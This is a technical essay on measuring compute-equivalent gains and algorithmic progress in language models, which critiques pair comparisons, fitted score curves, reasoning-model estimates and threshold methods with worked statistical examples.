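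A two-problem lead can easily be due to chance. Suppose the true solve rates on such problems were 8% for PaLM and 7% for Minerva. On a random set of 272 problems, Minerva would come out ahead about three times in ten, treating the two models' results as independent. In three independent comparisons like this, the weaker model would win at least one about two times in three. A researcher who kept only the highest gain would report that false win whenever it involved the largest ratio of compute.

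Flaws in the pairs have a similar effect. An undertrained large model is easier to beat, so it tends to produce a high ratio, which the rule keeps. Small errors in counting compute matter less. Minerva 8B was trained on an extra 164 billion tokens, about a fifth as many as in PaLM 8B's main training run. Including that compute and using exact parameter counts lowers the bound on MATH from 67 to about 52.

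Davidson and colleagues also warn that researchers are more likely to publish a comparison with a larger model when the model using their technique performs better, which biases the pairs available to later researchers towards high gains.

A safer method would require the smaller model to outscore the larger one by more than the sampling error, and would report the bound from every acceptable pair. MATH would easily pass this test, but OCWCourses would not, and neither would TempLAMA unless it has a very large number of questions.

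### Why the same numbers keep appearing

Some gains in the table are identical for unrelated techniques. Chain-of-thought prompting for joining letters and fine-tuning for solving MATH problems both have a gain of over 67. Few-shot prompting and answer-checking both have a gain of over 26. These gains match because all the models within each family, PaLM or GPT-3, were trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of training compute between two models is the ratio of their parameters. PaLM 540B is 67 times the size of PaLM 8B, and the largest GPT-3 model is 26 times the size of the one with 6.7 billion parameters.

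PaLM came in three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), so comparing them can give only three lower bounds on a gain: about 7, 9 and 67. Under the strict method, a technique with a true gain of 60 at every scale would be listed as "over 9", while true gains of 70 and 10,000 would both be listed as "over 67". We therefore learn little about how much better one technique is than another when their bounds are 67 and 9.

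Davidson and colleagues tried to get past these steps for Minerva by fitting a straight line to PaLM's scores against log compute. This gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1,700 on MATH, or 1.2 million when Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. They considered some of these figures implausibly high, which suggests that the line did not describe how PaLM's scores rise with compute.

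### The 400-fold estimate for LATS

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, a program that has a language model explore many possible sequences of actions, rate them and return to the promising ones. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 83.8% and GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt scored 80.1%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, which gives LATS a compute-equivalent gain of over 10 on HumanEval. LATS needed about 80 times as much compute to answer each question.

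The estimated gain is far larger, about 400, on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. LATS raised GPT-3.5's score from 32% to 71%, an increase of 39 points. Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) found in *FireAct* that GPT-4 scored about 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 there. If that gap reflects a tenfold increase in compute, and every tenfold increase adds the same 15 points, then a 39-point increase is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400.

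A line fits any two points exactly, so we can't check whether it is right. The line also has to extend far beyond the data, since GPT-4's best score in *FireAct* was 45%. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain, and we can use the published scores to gauge the uncertainty.

The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 depended on the prompt. The 71% for LATS also came from combining two prompting methods, while the 32% came from only one of them, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. With ReAct alone, LATS scored 63%, an increase of 31 points. Each choice changes the gain:

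| Prompt used to compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead in points | Gain if LATS adds 39 points | Gain if LATS adds 31 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 14.8 | 430 | 120 |
| Chain of thought | 17.0 | 200 | 67 |
| ReAct | 10.6 | 4,800 | 840 |

The tenfold difference in compute is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published the compute used for either model. The original calculation would give a gain of 66 instead of 400 if the true ratio were 5, and about 2,400 if it were 20. Zhou and colleagues also tested only 100 questions, and they gave LATS feedback on whether each answer was correct while it could still try again, which a model doesn't get when answering ordinary questions.

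The gain in this set-up was still probably over 10, since GPT-3.5 with LATS scored well above GPT-4 with any of the three prompts.

### Smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting

The original estimates for chain-of-thought prompting come from the paper that introduced it, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). On GSM8K, the technique raised PaLM 62B's score from 9.6% to 29.9%, well above the 17.9% that PaLM 540B reached without it, but lowered PaLM 8B's score from 4.9% to 4.1%. On two other mathematics benchmarks, SVAMP and AQuA, it also lowered PaLM 62B's score but raised PaLM 540B's by about 10 points on each. The pair method can't quantify the PaLM 540B improvements because there was no larger PaLM model for comparison.

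In Appendix B, Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate, using scores from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, so Lanham, Chen and colleagues had less reason to choose benchmarks that favor chain-of-thought prompting. For each benchmark, Davidson and colleagues drew a line through the scores of a 52-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model, both without the prompting. They then used the line to estimate how large a model without the prompting would have to be to match the smaller model with it.

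The gains were much smaller: 1.2 on MMLU, 1.3 on LogiQA, 1.4 on TruthfulQA and ARC's easier part, 1.5 on ARC's harder part, 1.7 on OpenBookQA and 2 on HellaSwag. These estimates also rely on two points, but they are more believable than the one for LATS because the larger model is 3.4 times the size of the smaller one, so gains of 1.2 to 2 fall between the two points.

AQuA is the exception. Its gain of 0.05 is meaningless because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one without chain-of-thought prompting. The line through their scores therefore sloped downwards, so a higher score corresponded to less compute, but the prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

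According to Davidson and colleagues, the gains were smaller because the new models were probably less undertrained than PaLM and because most of the new benchmarks involve little mathematics or symbolic reasoning. A later paper, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), supports the second explanation. It compared answers with and without chain-of-thought prompting for 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

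## Gains read from a score curve fitted to one model family

When a family includes several models with known training compute, researchers can fit a curve to their scores and estimate how much compute the family's training recipe would need to reach any other score. This gives a point estimate of the compute-equivalent gain, whereas a pair of published models usually gives only a lower bound. But the estimate is only as accurate as the curve, and most families have too few models to fit one precisely.

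### Fitting and inverting the curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores and training compute for several models of one family, all without the improvement.
2. Fit a logistic curve to the scores, with the base-10 logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score.
4. Divide that compute by the new model's training compute.

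With the chance level c and the highest attainable score m included, the logistic formula becomes

$$p = c + \frac{m - c}{1 + e^{-(a + s x)}}$$

where x, a and s are log compute, position and slope, as before. Solving for x at the new model's score gives the inverse:

$$x^* = \frac{1}{s}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}} - c}{m - p_{\text{new}}} - a\right], \qquad \mathrm{CEG} = \frac{10^{x^*}}{F_{\text{new}}}$$

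Researchers can fix c and m in advance or estimate both from the data. Estimating them leaves the curve with four parameters to fit, and few families have many more than four models.

The estimated gain depends strongly on the choice of c and m. Suppose an old recipe scores 40% with 10^24 FLOP and 50% with 10^25, and a new model scores 60% with 10^25. With c at 0 and m at 100%, the gain is 10. Raising c to 25% lowers the gain to 6.4. Keeping c at 25% and lowering m, the highest attainable score, to 65% raises the gain to 25. All three curves pass exactly through both of the old recipe's scores, so we can't use those scores to choose among them.

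The logistic shape is an assumption. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) prefers an S-shaped curve to a power law, the usual choice for pretraining loss, partly because S-shaped curves predict bounded scores better. The score predicted by a power law also has no lower limit as compute shrinks, so researchers who fit one have to discard their smallest runs.

### How errors grow

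If an old recipe scores 50% and gains 0.8 logits per decade of compute, a new model that scores 60% with the same compute is 0.41 logits higher. Dividing by the slope gives 0.51 decades, or a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.2.

Suppose the test has 198 questions, as GPQA Diamond does. For a model that answers half of them correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 198), or 3.6 percentage points. That is 0.14 logits, or 0.18 decades of compute, so a score one standard error higher or lower changes the gain by a factor of about 1.5. Even if we knew the curve exactly, a 95% interval around the gain of 3.2 would run from about 1.4 to 7.

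We never do know the curve exactly, and an error in the slope does more damage when the new score is further from the old one:

| Slope (logits per decade) | Gain from 50% to 60% | Gain from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 204 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 54 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 24 |

If the two errors are independent and the old model lies on the curve, the standard error of the gain in decades is approximately

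$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\sigma_p}{p(1-p)\,s}\right)^2 + \left(\log_{10}(\mathrm{CEG})\,\frac{\sigma_s}{s}\right)^2}$$

where σ_p is the standard error of the new score p and σ_s that of the slope. With a slope of 0.8 ± 0.2, one standard error is a factor of 1.7 for the model that scores 60% and 3.1 for the one that scores 80%. In the second case most of the uncertainty comes from the slope, so testing the new model on more questions would hardly help.

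Real families can be much worse than this. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, Llama 3.1 70B scores 45% on GPQA Diamond with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B scores 51% with 3.8 × 10^25. That slope of 8.8 points per decade of compute would make a ten-point improvement worth a factor of 14. But Epoch AI gives standard deviations of 2.3 and 3.1 points for the two scores. If we treat these as standard errors, the slope could easily be from 3 to 14 points per decade, and the gain from 5 to over 1,000. The family's smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't help much because it scores 25%, the same as guessing.

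Adding earlier versions to a family to get more data points makes the slope too steep, because newer versions usually have better training recipes as well as more compute. For example, Qwen1.5 72B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B score 19%, 43% and 58% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Their training compute rises only sixfold, so a line from the first to the last rises 50 points per tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI finds a rise of about 17 points across all the models with compute estimates. A ten-point improvement would be equivalent to 1.6 times as much compute on the Qwen line and 3.9 times as much on the general trend.

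### How well the curves extrapolate

A new model often scores higher than every model in the old family, so we have to extrapolate the fitted curve to estimate how much compute the old family would need to match it. Tests of how well these curves predict the scores of larger models therefore also show how far we can trust the gains.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted logistic sigmoids (S-shaped curves) to benchmark scores as a function of log compute. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues tried this kind of fit on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They fitted the curve to the first 80,000 training steps and forecast the scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The error averaged 5.5 points over ten benchmarks, but was close to zero on OpenBookQA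 and 13 points on CommonsenseQA.

On a benchmark where scores rise by 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, an error of 5.5 points changes the gain by a factor of 2.9, and an error of 13 points changes it by a factor of 12. This was a fairly easy test, since all the checkpoints came from one model with one recipe. On HellaSwag, the curve fitted the early data well but still missed the final score by 10.5 points.

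Forecasts can be badly wrong when the smaller models score near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted logistic curves to the smaller members of five model families and forecast the largest member's score on difficult benchmarks. The median error was 21 points. For Qwen2.5 on AIME, a competition mathematics test, a curve through the two smallest models forecast almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. A gain read from that curve would be far too small. The paper deliberately used cases where some models in the family scored zero, so the median error is probably smaller on benchmarks where the whole family does reasonably well.

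Their remedy is to make the benchmark gradually easier, such as by showing the model part of a worked solution. Small models then score above zero, and a single formula relates scores to both scale and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero in that formula forecasts scores on the original benchmark and lowers the median error to 4.3 points. The same approach could provide the slope needed to estimate a compute-equivalent gain on a hard test, if someone has written solutions to its problems and can run the old models.

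In their tests on Delphi, a set of models trained for scaling research, a version of the method had an average error of 3.3 points when they averaged several training runs at most sizes. With only the original run at each size, the error rose to 10.2 points. This is a problem for anyone who works with released models, because developers normally release one model of each size, so a family's scores include random variation between training runs that outsiders cannot measure.

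Purpose-built runs give better forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below 3 points for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, after dropping runs that scored within 5 points of chance. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) reports relative errors of about 4% for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but its sigmoid predicted scores from the larger models' measured loss on each task, which is easier than predicting them from compute.

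More data within the fitted range doesn't always show which curve shape is right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), sigmoids and straight lines fit scores almost equally well during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The two diverged only at higher compute, and which one forecast scores better varied by benchmark and training run.

### Estimates for the first reasoning models

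Ho and Berg applied the procedure to reasoning models in August 2025. They fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute and found the compute at which the curve reached each reasoning model's score. They calculated the gain by dividing that figure by the compute of the base model they believed the reasoning model was built on. Dividing by the reasoning model's own compute would have changed little, because they think reasoning training added less than 20% to the base model's compute.

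The OpenAI comparisons paired GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at medium and high reasoning effort, and o3 at high effort. The Anthropic comparisons paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both with and without "extended thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition.

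The estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 across the comparisons, which included o1's gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. The central estimate was about 10, which Ho and Berg think is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer architecture, at least on these benchmarks.

The gains differed between benchmarks, but not consistently. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The gain was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5 for OpenAI's models, but smaller for Anthropic's.

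The companies may have trained their models differently, but noise could also explain much of the difference between their gains. According to Epoch AI, GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP. At that slope, a shift of two standard errors in a single GPQA score would change the estimated gain fourfold. I would therefore not read much into two mathematics tests changing order between two companies.

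The estimates also depend on guesses about which models to compare. Ho and Berg assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and they call the link between GPT-4o and o3 speculative because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training compute, so the number they divide by is also a guess.

The analysis could not be extended to many other families. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Gemini had no compute estimates. DeepSeek had also partly trained V3, the base model for its reasoning model R1, on the output of an earlier version of R1, so the "old" recipe already contained some of the improvement.

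OpenAI improved its methods between GPT versions, so even the GPT series does not follow a single recipe. As with the three Qwen models, this makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain too small, and Ho and Berg warn that they may have underestimated the gain for this reason. The size of the bias is hard to judge. The non-reasoning models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B used almost the same training compute, yet Qwen scored 58% on MATH Level 5 and Llama 39%. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap is equivalent to a 13-fold difference in compute, which is as large as the central estimate for reasoning.

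To check how widely reasoning helps, Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of matching reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for both. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, and it raised scores by more than 5 points on most of the others. At slopes of 12 to 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 5-point gain is equivalent to using 2 to 2.6 times as much compute.

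Benchmarks with little improvement included GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. Mathematics is easier to check automatically and therefore easier to train for, and developers have also put more effort into it. This can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning models did better on some tests that use images and on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. The 10% may also be too low for ordinary work, since benchmarks tend to consist of the closed, checkable tasks on which reasoning helps most.

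### Longer answers don't count as training compute

A reasoning model scores higher partly because it writes much more before it answers. This uses more inference compute, the compute needed to run a model, but the horizontal axis of the score curve shows only training compute. A gain read from the curve therefore includes the benefit of the extra writing, expressed as training compute, but leaves out the inference compute it used.

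Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

Ho and Berg used the two modes to split the gain between reasoning training and longer thinking. They treated the gain without extended thinking as the effect of training, and divided the gain with extended thinking by that number to get the effect of longer thinking. If the gain were 3 without extended thinking and 9 with it, training and longer thinking would each contribute a factor of 3. They found that the two factors were about equal.

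Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), objects that this gives training too much credit, because the version without extended thinking already wrote longer answers. Using the same data, he drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of its output length. He then measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the line at its own output length. That gap is the improvement at equal length, and the rest comes from writing more:

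| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The straight-line fit is doubtful on Mock AIME, where the older model scored close to zero, but Ord found that longer output still accounted for most of the improvement when he fitted a sigmoid instead.

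Part of the disagreement comes from units, since Ord divides the gain in percentage points while Ho and Berg divide the gain in compute. By a rough conversion using Epoch AI's slopes, Claude's improvement at equal output length is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2 on MATH Level 5 and about 6 on GPQA Diamond. With the longest output, the factor is about 100 on both. The thinking budget therefore changes both the size of the gain and how the benchmarks compare.

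A different calculation also suggests that longer output could account for much of the gain. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), cites estimates that multiplying inference compute by 1,000 improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by 100. At that rate, making answers 30 times as long would improve performance about as much as multiplying training compute by 10, enough to account for all of Ho and Berg's central figure. This is only a plausibility check, because the estimates come partly from experiments on board games.

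An estimate would be easier to interpret if it held output length fixed or gave the gain at several lengths. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) partly does this by comparing models trained on worked reasoning with models trained on ordinary answers, at equal size, equal training compute and equal inference compute. A reasoning model with 3 billion parameters scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics, slightly above the 53.7% of an ordinary model with 14 billion. On open-ended general questions, it scored 1.4 points below the larger model. Reasoning was worth a bit more than a 4.7-fold increase in size on mathematics and a bit less on general questions. But the small model uses more inference compute than the large one once its answers are more than 4.7 times as long.

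### Why newer models are harder to place on the curve

Epoch AI's February 2026 review of efficiency estimates includes only one for reasoning models, by Ho and Berg. According to the review, there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

Pretraining compute has also become a less accurate measure of the compute developers use for training. Epoch AI puts the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of its base model's pretraining. Ord points out that a chart from xAI suggests its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Dividing by pretraining compute alone would then give twice the gain that dividing by the combined compute would. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, so the order of models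 along the horizontal axis no longer matches the order of their release.

Researchers have continued to measure how much thinking raises scores, without converting the result to compute. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, reports how many logits models gain from larger thinking budgets. From low to medium, they gained 0.42 on spatial and intuitive tasks and 0.17 on tasks about satisfying constraints. If a tenfold increase in training compute added 0.8 logits in both categories, these gains would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3.4 and 1.6. From medium to high, the largest gain was 0.26, on logical reasoning, and the gain on spatial tasks was about half that. The ranking of skills by how much they benefit from thinking can therefore change with the budget, as the Claude results also suggest.

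*ActuBench* (2026), a test of insurance mathematics, compares six models with thinking switched on and off. Thinking added 3.5 points on average and multiplied the cost of an answer by about 2.5. One model lost 2 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98%. Scores this high are very hard to convert into compute-equivalent gains. With a slope of 0.8 logits per tenfold increase in compute, Claude's improvement would be equivalent to using 500 times as much compute. If 1% of the answer key were wrong, capping scores at 99%, the same improvement would be equivalent to using 3,000 times as much.

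### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b on MMLU

A fitted curve can also measure the total progress between two dates. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from August 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3 from 2020, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match its score. The estimate implies a compute-equivalent gain of 2 to 5 times per year.

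The two models used similar compute, so the comparison needs no adjustment for scale. Over the roughly five years between them, a yearly rate of 2 compounds to a total gain of about 40 and a yearly rate of 5 to about 4,000, so the range is wider than it looks. The curve is fitted to several generations of GPT models, so it is probably too steep, which would make the estimate too low.

This total includes the effect of every change OpenAI made. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token. It is also a reasoning model with adjustable effort, so some of its lead over GPT-3 comes from longer answers. That share is probably smaller than it would be on a mathematics test, because working through a problem in writing helps little on most MMLU questions. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on the output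 of larger models, the calculation also omits the compute used to train those models.

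## The smallest training compute that reaches a given score

The threshold method fixes a score and tracks how the training compute used to reach it falls over time. This avoids the fitted curve that researchers need when the old and new models have different scores. Researchers list the models that reach the score in order of release and keep each one that used less compute than every model before it. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time.

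Suppose five models score at least 60% on some benchmark:

| Release | Training compute (FLOP) | New record? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 10^24 | Yes, as the first model |
| July 2023 | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| January 2024 | 2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| July 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | No |
| January 2025 | 5 × 10^22 | Yes |

The line through the three records falls by 0.65 decades a year, so the annual rate is 10^0.65, or about 4.5.

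This calculation requires no assumption about how scores rise with compute and no extrapolation to models nobody has trained. But it gives the least compute developers have used to reach a score, which may be more than they needed. If the first model in the table scored 75%, its recipe could probably have reached 60% with less than 10^24 FLOP. Part of the later fall in compute would then come from developers choosing to train smaller models, not from better recipes. If a later model scores well above 60%, the fall instead understates how much recipes improved.

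### AlexNet's accuracy from 2012 to 2019

The method goes back to Hernandez and Brown, who found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold. Their estimate comes from 16 image classifiers. They retrained most of these and counted the compute each one used before it reached AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the share of images for which the correct label was among the network's five best guesses.

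Five networks after AlexNet set records for the least training compute needed to reach this target. They were, in order, GoogLeNet, MobileNet, two versions of ShuffleNet, and EfficientNet. MobileNet needed 11 times less compute than AlexNet, and the two ShuffleNets needed 21 and 25 times less. The other ten networks set no record, and two of them used more compute than AlexNet. ResNet-50 needed almost twice as much as the older GoogLeNet, although it was more accurate once fully trained. Compute measured at such a low threshold therefore doesn't reflect this important improvement in accuracy.

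The estimated gain depends heavily on whether training compute is counted only until the model reaches the target score or for the whole run. In machine translation, the transformer matched an older system called Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through its training run. Counting compute only up to that point gives the 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown report, while counting the whole run would give a 12-fold gain. For released language models, researchers usually know only the final score and the compute of the whole run, so they can't tell how much compute the model needed to reach the target.

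Small choices also affected the AlexNet result. AlexNet's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points in the last 28 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped before those passes, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate (the size of each training update) gradually instead of in sudden steps. This often increased the newer networks' measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

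### Easy and hard thresholds

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for image classification fell at different levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's best guess. The last column converts their halving times to annual rates:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time in months | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
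| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | About 250,000× |

The halving time varies about tenfold across thresholds, but nearly all of the change comes at the highest one. Hernandez and Brown found similar rates at two thresholds, with efficiency doubling every 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months for ResNet-50's. These results are compatible if rates stay fairly stable until the threshold approaches the highest score that older training recipes can reach.

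An annual rate of 250,000 near that limit is weak evidence of how much the compute needed for an ordinary level of accuracy has fallen. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that an easy threshold instead makes better recipes look less important, because developers can reach it with an early recipe and a modest increase in compute.

### A 50-fold fall on MMLU-Pro

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, set a threshold of 15% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. This score is corrected for guessing and is equivalent to answering about 24% of questions correctly. Their data covers models released from October 2022 to March 2025 and excludes reasoning models.

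Among models from major developers, the smallest training compute that reached a score of 15% fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Both models scored not far above the threshold, at 16.6% and 18.0% respectively.

The annual rate depends on the end date. The smallest training compute that reached the threshold fell 50-fold between January 2023, when a model first passed it, and July 2024, when Nvidia published its Minitron paper. That is about 14× a year. No major developer had beaten that record by March 2025, so the rate over the whole period is about 6× a year. A line fitted only to record-setting models gives the higher rate because it leaves out the time since the last record.

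When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the smallest training compute that reached a given score fell about 8,000-fold. They mention this only as an unreported result and don't identify the model responsible. If the comparison still starts with Flan UL2, the unidentified model used about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 20,000 times less than GPT-3. If it had a billion parameters, it would have seen fewer than 3 billion tokens. A model that small could hardly have learned enough from scratch in so little training, so the figure probably leaves out compute used to train an earlier model.

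### Compute used to train a teacher

Minitron 4B shows how much compute such a record can leave out. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) describe making it from Nemotron-4 15B, a 15.6-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had trained on 8 trillion tokens. They pruned the network, removing its less important parts, and retrained what remained to imitate the original model's predictions. They did this in two steps, first making an 8-billion-parameter model and then shrinking it to 4 billion.

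The final retraining used only 94 billion tokens, and this accounts for all of the 10^21.4 FLOP in the MMLU-Pro comparison. Running the teacher during retraining took more compute than training the student did, because the teacher was almost four times as large. The following estimates count 2 operations per parameter per token for running a model, a third of the figure for training, and assume that the 8-billion-parameter step also used 94 billion tokens:

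| Compute included | Cumulative FLOP | Compared with Flan UL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B's own retraining | 2.4 × 10^21 | About 50 times less |
| Running the teacher during that retraining | 5.3 × 10^21 | 24 times less |
| Making the 8-billion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10^22 | 10 times less |
| Training the teacher | 7.6 × 10^23 | 6 times more |

Muralidharan and colleagues also compared 4-billion-parameter models trained with and without a teacher, using equal compute for the final training run, including the compute used to run the teacher. The model trained from scratch scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing, while the model pruned in two steps and taught by the larger model scored 42%. On HellaSwag, the pruned model's lead was much smaller, at 52% to 46%. A threshold on MMLU would therefore show much more progress from distillation than a threshold on HellaSwag.

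Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. A company that already has a strong model can make a small one with little additional compute, and the student's compute alone is a reasonable measure of what that takes. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher therefore sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models from catch-up estimates. But a company without a suitable teacher can't reproduce Minitron 4B with 10^21.4 FLOP. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that their method reduces the compute for the whole family of 15-, 8- and 4-billion-parameter models by a factor of only 1.8, because someone still has to train the largest one.

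Researchers often can't make the adjustment. Ho and colleagues point out that companies rarely disclose whether they distilled a model. They add that even o3, a leading model when it came out, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Developers also train many models on text that other models wrote, and outsiders don't know how much compute that text required.

### Score levels on a ten-benchmark index

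Scher applied the threshold method to the Intelligence Index, which was an average of ten benchmarks at the time. He combined the index scores with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, kept models whose estimates Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely", and fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. To test each line, he removed one record-setting model at a time, updated the list of records and fitted the line again:

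| Index score reached | Records | Months from first to last record | Annual rate | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 29 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 6 | 28 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 8 | 28 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 7 | 12 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 5 | 9 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 5 | 8 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 6 | 8 | 16× | 9× to 17,000× |
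| 45 | 6 | 7 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 2× | – |
| 55 | 2 | 2 | 11× | – |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 6× | – |

The median rate is 16× a year. Scher also calculated a weighted average of the slopes, which gives 57× a year. He chose the weights by judgement and gave the top three levels zero weight. His own estimate of catch-up progress, which also draws on other research, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

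The most extreme rates come from short periods. At a score of 45, the fitted training compute falls about 300-fold in just under seven months, which extrapolates to 30,000× per year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first listed model to reach that score, in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated ten times less compute. Scher notes that training recipes did not improve tenfold in that week.

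The low rate at a score of 50 is no more reliable. It comes from two models released 36 days apart, the second of which used about 7% less compute. Estimates of training compute have errors far larger than 7%, so a tiny revision could make the 2× rate much larger or mean that the second model didn't set a record.

The rates at score levels 5, 15 and 20 are more trustworthy because each is based on at least six records over more than two years. They lie between 9× and 16×, and they stay between 8× and 33× when any one model is removed. The rate at 20 is perhaps the most reliable, because the first model on its list, GPT-4, scored 21.5, just above the threshold. GPT-4 is also the first model on the lists for the lower levels, but it probably used far more compute than its recipe needed to score 5.

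Two models from one developer show progress of a similar size. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used 11 times less training compute. With thinking switched on, it outscored the older model but wrote about seven times as many tokens. Longer answers don't explain the whole reduction in training compute, because Scher found that the base versions of the two models, before post-training, scored very close to each other on a different set of benchmarks. The reduction is equivalent to about 46× a year.

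### The dispute over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B

A commenter on Scher's post argued that the result depended mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people in the field believe their developers used very large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient recipes. Catching up with such a model is easier than with an efficient one, and the commenter suggested measuring the two kinds of catching up separately.

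Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year, while the median stayed at about 16×. Without Grok 3, the rate at a score of 45 was still over 3,000×. The commenter accepted that the two models weren't the main cause of the high estimate but still thought the drop to 44× was large, given that Grok 3 alone probably caused it.

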